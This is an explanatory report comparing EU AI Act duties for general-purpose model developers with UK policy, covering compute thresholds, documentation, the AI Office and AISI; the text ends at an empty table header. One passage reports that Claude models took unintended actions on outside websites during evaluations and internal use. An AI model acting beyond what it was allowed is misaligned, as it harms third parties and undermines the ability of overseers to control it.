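# Transparency and evaluation duties for AI model developers under the EU AI Act and UK policy

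## The EU AI Act and the UK approach: origins, institutions and dates

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sets binding rules for products that use artificial intelligence and, in a separate chapter, for the large models that many of those products run on. Companies that develop such models must document each model and disclose what they trained it on. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has no comparable statute. British governments have relied on general principles that existing regulators apply, voluntary promises by the companies, and a state body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), that tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation.

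### Models, systems and three overlapping names

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a very large body of data and able to do many different tasks. Most of the training is self-supervised, meaning the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts (in a language model, the next fragment of text), so nobody has to label the examples by hand. A model that predicts text well enough can also translate, summarise, write software and answer questions. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 because other people build on such models.

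An AI model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes what EU law calls an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The developer can add those components itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can also leave them to others, by selling companies access to the model over the internet or publishing the model for anyone to download. An insurer's claims assistant, a tutoring app and a hospital's note-taking tool may all run on the same model. Training a model of the most advanced class costs tens of millions of euros, according to an estimate cited in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Connecting a product to an existing model costs very little by comparison, so a few developers supply thousands of products.

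A flaw in an AI model can reach every product that runs on it, but the companies selling those products cannot see how the developer trained it. Some of these companies have legal duties of their own, which they can meet only if the developer gives them enough information. The European Commission gives this as the main reason for having rules on models.

These models go by several names, whose meanings differ slightly. "General-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, is the EU's legal term. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. In practice, the term covers mostly the same models as "foundation model",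 which has no legal force in the EU or the UK.

"Frontier model" is a narrower term. It means a model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model can leave the category when more capable ones appear. British policy prefers this term, though no British statute defines it and official usage has varied. The competition regulator reported on "foundation models" in September 2023, the government's summit that November dealt with "frontier AI", and by early 2024 officials were writing of "highly capable general purpose AI". The nearest EU equivalent is the "GPAI model with systemic risk", a class for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with a training compute threshold to make the test workable. When British politicians promise rules for "the most powerful" models, they mean something close to this class, not the much larger group of all GPAI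 models.

### How the EU came to regulate models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI according to its use. The proposal would have banned a few practices and put heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling borders. Chatbots and deepfakes would have needed a label, and nearly everything else would have faced no new rules. The scheme depended on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intended and described in its instructions and sales material.

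That worked for a tool that ranks CVs but worked badly for a model with no particular purpose, because the developer could truthfully state that it intended no high-risk use. The whole burden would then fall on whichever company later used the model for a high-risk purpose, although that company knew least about how the model worked.

In December 2022, the member states' governments adopted a negotiating position in the Council that included provisions on "general purpose AI systems" but left most of the content for the Commission to settle later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a week earlier. By the time the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the subject had become central to the negotiations. The Parliament wanted specific duties for developers of foundation models, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In November 2023, France,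 Germany and Italy objected and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct, out of concern that binding rules would put Europe's young developers at a disadvantage.

The negotiators settled in December 2023 on two tiers, with modest duties for every GPAI model and heavier ones for models with systemic risk. The result is Chapter V of the Act:

- Articles 51 and 52 set out which models count as posing systemic risk and how providers notify the Commission of them.
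- Article 53 contains the duties of all GPAI providers.
- Article 54 obliges providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.
- Article 55 adds the duties for models with systemic risk.
- Article 56 provides for codes of practice that spell out how to comply.

The compromise is clearest in Article 56, which provides for a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act sets out the duties in only a few paragraphs and leaves the detail to the Code, which independent experts drafted with input from about 1,000 stakeholders. The Code was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared in July, a few weeks before the duties began.

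The EU AI Act therefore contains two sets of rules. The rules on AI systems depend on the context in which a system is used, while the rules on models, according to the European Commission, apply to the model itself, regardless of how it is used.

### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply in stages.

| Date | What starts to apply |
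|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; definitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers, for models new to the EU market from that day |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the model duties; labelling rules for chatbots and synthetic content |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |
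| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as border control (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

For its first year, the chapter on models was binding, but nobody could enforce it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, spent that year helping providers to comply, receiving information from them and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Its formal powers took effect on 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, they have been in force for four months, and providers of the older models still have until August 2027 to comply. Any judgement about how well the duties work has to allow for this short record.

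EU documents also use "transparency" for the labelling rules that began on the same day, which can cause confusion. Those rules apply to AI systems and require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine or when a video is synthetic. The duties on models cover what a developer reveals about the model, mostly to authorities and other businesses.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, set the last two dates in the table. It dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before the original high-risk deadline. Legislators delayed that deadline because the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Neither problem arose for models, since the Code of Practice already existed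 and a single supervisor in Brussels was already at work.

The Omnibus amended only one paragraph of the chapter on models, Article 56(6), and left the chapter's dates and the duties in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The Commission could previously approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. Now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect anyway, since following one does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Commission found the GPAI Code adequate in August 2025, so the amendment makes little practical difference to its signatories.

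Changes elsewhere in the European Union's amending law touch model developers at the edges:

- Article 25(4) now expressly covers companies that supply an AI model for use in a high-risk system. They must agree in writing with the system's provider what information, technical access and help they will give, and a breach can lead to a fine. Because the article belongs to the high-risk rules, it waits until December 2027.
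- A new Article 4a allows developers of models, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity in order to find and correct bias. It obliges nobody to do so.
- Article 75 gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It also gives the Office charge of AI within the very largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some sensitive fields, among them policing and regulated products.

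Of these changes, the one to Article 75 will probably affect a large developer most, because one regulator will now oversee both its model and the chatbot it sells based on that model.

### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024. The Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, and the Act's references to the Office legally mean the Commission. Decisions about a model developer therefore rest with the same institution that proposes EU laws and negotiates EU trade policy. The Commission has exclusive authority over GPAI models in all member states, whereas national authorities supervise most other AI systems.

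A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists, which supports the AI Office, first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the Office's lead scientific adviser. There are continuing concerns about whether the Office has enough staff of its own. The Omnibus added a clause requiring that it receive adequate resources, but the clause gives no figure and leaves the budget to the usual procedure.

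### The UK: principles first, legislation later

British policy, unlike the EU's, initially relied on existing regulators rather than a general AI law. The prevailing view among officials and legislators since 2018 had been that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", a phrase quoted in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2024), an overview by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. They reasoned that existing regulators knew their own sectors and could deal with AI there.

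The Conservative government of Rishi Sunak turned this view into a programme in March 2023, in a white paper with the title *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. It proposed no new regulator and no legal definition of AI. It offered five principles:

- safety, security and robustness: AI should work reliably, and those responsible for it should keep its risks under review;
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk warrants;
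- fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unlawfully;
- accountability: someone identifiable should answer for what the system does;
- contestability and redress: people whom a decision harms should be able to dispute it.

The principles are not binding and are addressed to regulators, not companies. Each regulator was to interpret them within its existing powers. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office would do so for data protection, the Competition and Markets Authority for markets, and the medicines regulator for medical software. This approach suits AI used in a particular setting, such as a hospital or a bank. It suits general-purpose models much less well, for the same reason that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not suit them. If a company trains a model and sells access to it, the data protection regulator may have questions about personal data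 and the competition regulator about market power, but none of these bodies is responsible for assessing whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

In November 2023, the UK government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up the AI Safety Institute, staffed mostly by technical experts. The institute's founding mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 to signal a focus on crime and national security. AISI tests frontier models, often before release, and publishes research on their risks. It is part of the government but is not a regulator. It does not issue licences or fines, and it has no statutory right of access to models.

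In February 2024 the government published its response to the consultation on the white paper. It kept the principles and the reliance on existing regulators, but conceded that legislation would probably come eventually. It set no date and said it would act only when "confident that it is the right thing to do", as quoted by the IAPP.

Labour went further in opposition. Its manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Within weeks of winning, Keir Starmer's new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, compares the two passages and calls the second "somewhat more tentative". The list of legislation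 for that session did not include an AI bill.

No bill followed in 2025 either. Early that year ministers delayed a short bill on frontier models, and press reports linked the decision to a wish not to diverge from the new Trump administration. By June ministers were planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, over which the government was in open conflict with the creative industries. They had put that bill off to the next parliamentary session.

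That session opened on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of them about AI. The closest are a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and a Regulating for Growth Bill, whose stated aim is to cut unnecessary regulation. By then the manifesto promise was almost two years old, and the government had not published a draft AI bill. Debate about a British AI statute has revived since September 2026.

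### Who is responsible for AI in Britain now

Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and promptly abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy since Sunak created it in 2023. Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported that universities and technology organisations had criticised the move when details first emerged. The Institute for Government, a think tank, defended the department as a sensible grouping of related policies.

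AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI itself moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July 2026, also announced an AI Taskforce close to the prime minister, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI. Louise Haigh is the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reports that Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister in the abolished department, is Minister for Artificial Intelligence and attends cabinet. He holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Online safety moved to the culture department.

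AISI is now nearer the centre of power but still lacks legal powers. The UK government describes the Taskforce's job as covering growth, prosperity and transforming public services, and does not mention regulating developers.

### The duties side by side

The EU's requirements for model developers fall under five headings, and the British position differs from one to the next:

- Technical documentation (Article 53). Providers must keep a technical file on each model for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need. The UK has only the general transparency principle.
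- Training data and copyright (Article 53). Providers must publish a summary of the content they trained on and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. British copyright law applies to developers in the UK, without a comparable duty to disclose.
- Risk assessment and model evaluation (Article 55, models with systemic risk only). Providers must test their models, reduce the risks they find and protect the models against theft and attack. The UK relies on voluntary commitments and on AISI's testing.
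- Serious incidents (Article 55, models with systemic risk only). Providers must track them and report them to the AI Office. No UK law puts a matching duty on model developers as such.
- Answering to a regulator. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and impose fines. No British regulator has powers designed for general-purpose models.

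## Which models and developers the rules cover

The EU AI Act's model duties apply only to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the heavier duties apply only if the model also poses systemic risk. The Act defines both classes by what a model can do. Because ability is hard to measure and harder to predict before training, the Commission in practice relies on the amount of computation used in training, which developers already track.

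### When a model counts as general-purpose

The legal definition requires "significant generality", which a company cannot easily measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a working test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

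The compute threshold is based on the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training) as general enough. To convert that size into an amount of compute, the Commission looked at eight widely used models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The consultation draft had proposed a lower figure, 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The Commission raised it because the smaller models among its first examples came from universities and non-profit groups, which had trained them only for research.

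The compute test can misclassify models, so the European Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because transcription is a narrow task. The same is true of models that only play chess or predict the weather. A model below 10²³ FLOP still meets the definition if it is unusually versatile.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines' official page offers only the version of 18 July 2025.

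### Working out the compute

For most large language models, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, and then working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

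Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 63 times the 10²³ figure for general-purpose models but below 10²⁵, where the presumption of systemic risk begins. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold.

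Developers may also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one example from the European Commission, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on processors capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At half of peak speed, that is about 10²³ FLOP. Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

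The training compute total for the systemic-risk threshold includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities: the main training run ("pre-training"), any fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the production of private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, the production of publicly available synthetic data and the training of a larger "teacher" model from which the new model learns, a technique known as distillation.

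### The presumption of systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*), meaning capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. This presumption applies to the 405-billion-parameter model but not the 70-billion-parameter one.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects an estimate before pre-training starts. The developer of the larger model would therefore have to send its notification before the model existed. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain the method. The developer of the smaller model need not notify anyone, but it must keep tracking the model's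 total compute, because later training adds to it.

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and the European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them, and details of the model's design and data. Safeguards do not count in the provider's favour, because the Commission considers that a model whose risks need safeguards still has those risks. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. A provider whose model is just above the threshold may have a stronger case once rival models are far more advanced, because "most advanced" is not a fixed level.

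Lawyers disagree about what puts a model in the systemic-risk class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not enough, and that a model must also present a systemic risk. The Act defines that risk separately, as a significant impact on the EU market that comes from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The wording of Article 51 favours the Commission's view that capabilities are enough, because a model need meet only one of the article's conditions, and having high-impact capabilities is one of them. Article 52 gives the paper's argument some support, since it lets a provider avoid classification by proving that a capable model poses no systemic risk.

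The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

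*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes that the Commission designate ESM3, a protein-design model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, as a systemic-risk model. The proposal's weak point is that only general-purpose models can enter that class. The guidelines' working test does not identify ESM3 as general-purpose, because it produces proteins rather than language or pictures. Supporters of designation would have to persuade the Commission that work on proteins involves a wide range of distinct tasks.

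### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune a model that another developer trained. The Commission treats them as providers only if they change the model significantly. Its indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of its own documents would use 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one five-thousandth of that threshold. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens. The European Commission therefore expects, in its *General FAQ*, that the vast majority of those who build on existing models will stay outside the rules.

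If the modifying company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, it must instead use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

| | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| One third of it | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
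| Further training needed to reach that | 5 trillion tokens | 5.2 trillion tokens |
| Threshold if the original compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training needed to reach that | 79 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |

For the smaller model, not knowing the training compute lowers the threshold by a factor of 63. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore bring its customers closer to being regulated as providers, although anyone who knows the parameter and token counts can avoid this by using the formula above.

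A company that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the company must notify the European Commission. Modifying a model could also bring it into the systemic-risk class for the first time. The Commission counts the compute used to train any existing model that a developer builds on, so a company that trained the 70-billion-parameter model on a further 8.8 trillion tokens would bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP.

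The Commission concedes that few modifications are this large today and calls the rule forward-looking. The rule's weakness is that it measures only the amount of training, not its purpose. Brief training that targets a model's refusals could change the model's risks more than training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

### The open-source exemption

Developers who release a model openly and for free can be exempt from some of the EU rules. Those who qualify need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, prepare information for companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Legislators reasoned that publishing a model already makes it transparent. But publication reveals little about the training data, so these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

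To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. Many models that companies advertise as "open" would fail on one of these points. A licence may forbid particular dangerous uses, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out groups of users.

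Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The Commission's definition of charging includes offering the model only on a website that carries paid advertisements, or requiring users to provide personal data for anything beyond security. Optional paid support does not end the exemption.

Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the open-source exemption. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could avoid the documentation duties by releasing it under a suitable licence, but doing the same would not exempt the developer of the larger model from any duty.

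### Developers outside the EU, and older models

The rules apply wherever a developer is based. A company in California or London becomes a provider when its model reaches the EU market, whether as a download, through paid access over the internet or inside a phone app. Unless the open-source exemption applies, it must first appoint an authorised representative established in the EU. The AI Office assumed providers had done so when it sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm acts as such a representative, which gives him first-hand knowledge but also a commercial interest.

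A model can also reach Europe through another company's product. For example, an American developer might supply its model to an American software firm, which builds it into a product and sells that product in France. The European Commission regards the developer as the model's provider unless the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use in the EU. In that case, the software firm becomes the provider and takes on the duties for the model.

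The grace period for older models, which runs until August 2027, may also cover some newer versions, because the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. An improved version released in 2026 could therefore have until August 2027 to comply if the first version from the same run was on the market before August 2025, but a model from a new run could not qualify. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them or reconstruct records where that is impossible or disproportionately hard, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

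### Models that stay inside the company

Developers commonly use a model themselves before they sell it, and they may never sell some models. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it publicly. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use. He contrasts the Act with California's SB 53, a 2025 law that expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

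The Act's wording leaves it unclear whether a model used only in-house is covered. The Act applies to companies that place a model "on the market". For AI systems, it adds a second trigger, "putting into service", whose definition expressly includes a company's own use. There is no such trigger for models, which suggests that a model used only in-house falls outside the Act. However, the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for "distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, and Pistillo points out that other EU legislation counts use in a company's own business as commercial activity.

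The European Commission's guidelines partly support this broader reading. They treat a model as on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This would cover a bank that built its own general-purpose model and used it to vet loan applicants. It is less clear whether the rules cover an AI developer that uses an unreleased model to help build the next one, because the Act exempts models used solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

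Pistillo concludes that internal use can bring a model under the Act once the model is part of a working AI system, unless the company developed and uses it only for scientific research. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI after training, instead says the Act has "carve-outs" for internal deployment. Pistillo's reading is more convincing when staff rely on a model every day to build commercial products, because that is hard to describe as only scientific research. It is weaker for a model that a company uses only in its American offices, because the Act still requires supply or use in the EU.

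Much of the problem disappears if the developer later sells the model in Europe, because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of pre-training and so cover the earlier months of internal use. The gap remains for models that are never released. This gap matters in practice, since Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites during evaluations and internal use.

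### Compute as a measure of risk

The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability but prefers it for practical reasons. A single number reflects both the size of a model and the amount of training data, and a developer can estimate it without an agreed test of intelligence. The estimate is also available before training, when a regulator can still ask for precautions, whereas benchmark results require a trained model. A pool of outside experts advised on the choice, and the European Commission (2025) lists a study of compute thresholds among their six reports.

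The most familiar objection to a fixed compute threshold is that better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, a model as capable as the 405-billion-parameter one would need only 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, which is below the threshold. Meanwhile, faster and cheaper chips make it easier to train unremarkable models with enough compute to exceed it. Over time, a fixed threshold will miss some important models and include some unimportant ones. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and mentions both trends, but the figure has not changed. Designation and rebuttal can correct individual mistakes, but each model requires a separate procedure.

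The rules have a larger gap for distilled models. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher model, keep it in-house and sell a smaller model that learned from it. The smaller model's total would include the compute the teacher used to produce private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher, so it could stay well below 10²⁵ FLOP. If it were as capable as the most advanced models, it would still belong in the systemic-risk class, because Article 51 classifies models by capability and uses compute only to presume it. But the European Commission currently requires notification only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when a model already above it undergoes a large enough modification, so the Commission would have to find the distilled model itself.

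Developers also spend more and more compute after pre-training. Compute that changes the model counts towards the total, as when a training program rewards correct answers and adjusts the parameters to make them more likely. Inference, the computing a finished model does each time it answers, does not count, although a model that reasons at length before answering can solve harder problems without further training. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds remain useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but are not a system for governing them after training.

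This criticism is too strong if applied to the whole EU regime, because the duties to manage systemic risk continue while a model is in use. The European Commission also notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model below the training-compute threshold as posing systemic risk. The criticism does apply to a model trained with modest compute that becomes highly capable when given enough time to reason, since its developer has no duty to notify the Commission.

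The figures also come from the developers themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter in which the Future Society and other campaign groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute. Even an honest estimate can put a model on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used slightly more than 10²⁵ and still be within the permitted 30% margin of error. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which developers the Commission should question first, but it is a much weaker guide to how dangerous a particular model is.

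### The UK has no legal class of model

No statute defines a general-purpose or frontier model in the UK, so the 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP thresholds have no legal effect there, and the two example models have the same legal status.

British policy on frontier models mainly covers developers that agree to take part. A developer can sign a set of promises, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, or let AISI test its models. No law requires it to do either, however powerful its models are.

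General law can apply to any developer, depending on what the company does rather than what kind of model it has. Data protection law applies if a developer within its scope trains on personal data, copyright law if it copies protected works in the UK, and consumer law if it sells to the British public. A small firm with a modest model can face all three, and having a more capable model adds no duties under them.

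Labour's manifesto promise would have required a test for deciding which companies had "the most powerful" models, but ministers have never published one. A bill could use a compute threshold, a test of capabilities or a list of named companies. A compute threshold would have the same problems with distillation and inference as the EU's. Meanwhile, a UK developer that sells access to its model in the EU has to apply the EU's thresholds.

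## Technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on a model

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to describe it in writing for two audiences, unless the open-source exemption applies. The provider must keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request (Article 53(1)(a)). It must also give information to downstream developers, the companies that want to build the model into their own products (Article 53(1)(b)).

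The Act lists the minimum content in two annexes, one for authorities and one for downstream developers. The information for downstream developers must also give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act, so a provider that supplies every listed item could still break the law.

### What the annexes require

The file for the authorities starts with a general description of the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* requires this description to cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. The provider must then explain how it developed the model, including the main design choices and the reasons for them, the source and amount of the data, the methods for detecting unsuitable data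 and bias, the training compute, and the energy consumption. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and how the software components fit together. Providers that follow the Code of Practice cover these items under its separate safety chapter.

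Downstream developers receive most of the general description that authorities receive, but much less about how the model was developed. The European Commission's *Annex XII* adds facts that an engineer needs, such as the maximum length of an input and the software versions the model works with. The only training information it requires is the type and source of the data and how the provider selected and cleaned it. It does not cover compute, energy, design choices or bias detection.

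Neither annex requires test results from the provider of an ordinary model, but under Article 53 the technical documentation for authorities must include "the results of its evaluation". Annex XI sets only the minimum contents of that documentation, so a cautious provider would include its test results.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines the requirements of both annexes in a single form. Signatories must record everything the form covers, though they may use a different layout. The form gives a recommended length for most written answers, from 20 words on the architecture to 400 on the training process. These lengths total about 3,000 words, of which downstream developers see roughly 1,100.

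| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release dates, any model it derives from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Tools, hardware and software for integration | No | No | Yes |
| Training methods and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
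| Type and source of data, and how the provider processed it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Measures against unsuitable data and bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |

For the example model with 70 billion parameters, the AI Office would see a compute figure of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a national authority would see 10²⁴ FLOP. A downstream developer would learn only that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters, although Annex XII requires the exact number.

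The compute used to train the original model matters to a company that wants to retrain it heavily, because the company becomes a provider at a much lower threshold if it cannot establish that compute. Some developers reveal the parameter count in the model's name. Otherwise the company has to ask for it, and has a good argument that it needs the figure to work out its own legal position.

The energy figures may be hard to compare between providers. On the form, providers report training energy in megawatt-hours, but each may choose and describe its own method, or enter "N/A" if a hardware or cloud supplier withholds essential data. For inference, they report the computation used in a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, rather than energy, because energy use also depends on the equipment. The Commission can prescribe a measurement method. It has consulted companies on measurement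 and a possible energy label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

### Deadlines, records and trade secrets

Providers that follow the Code must publish contact details that authorities and downstream developers can use to request information. They should give downstream developers the relevant parts of the form without waiting for a request. If a developer needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the provider must supply it within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at most, except in exceptional circumstances.

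The AI Office sets a deadline in each request and must state the legal basis and purpose. It may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work. National authorities send their requests through the Office, typically when examining a high-risk system built on another company's model.

When a model changes, the provider must update the documentation and keep the old versions until ten years after the model first went on the market. If the provider replaces a version in the ninth year, it has to keep that version for only one more year.

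Providers may withhold information from downstream developers to protect trade secrets, including when those developers ask follow-up questions. The authorities may receive such information because the Act obliges them to protect it. The Transparency chapter has no procedure for deciding whether a provider's refusal to a downstream developer is justified, but the developer can complain to the AI Office.

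The public has no right to see any of these documents. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises the Code for only encouraging signatories to consider publishing them. The public does get a separate summary of the training data.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the documentation duties. All these companies have the same statutory duties, but a company outside the Code has no agreed form or 14-day limit to follow.

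### Example: a recruitment tool

Suppose a company in Lyon sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. It pays for access to a language model over the internet and adds its own instructions, scoring rules and user interface. The tool is high-risk under the Act, and employment systems fall under the December 2027 deadline, according to the National Law Review.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes what suppliers may need to share for each of these duties. The proposals go well beyond what the recruitment company would learn from the Code's form.

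| The company's duty | What the form provides | What the company may still need |
|---|---|---|
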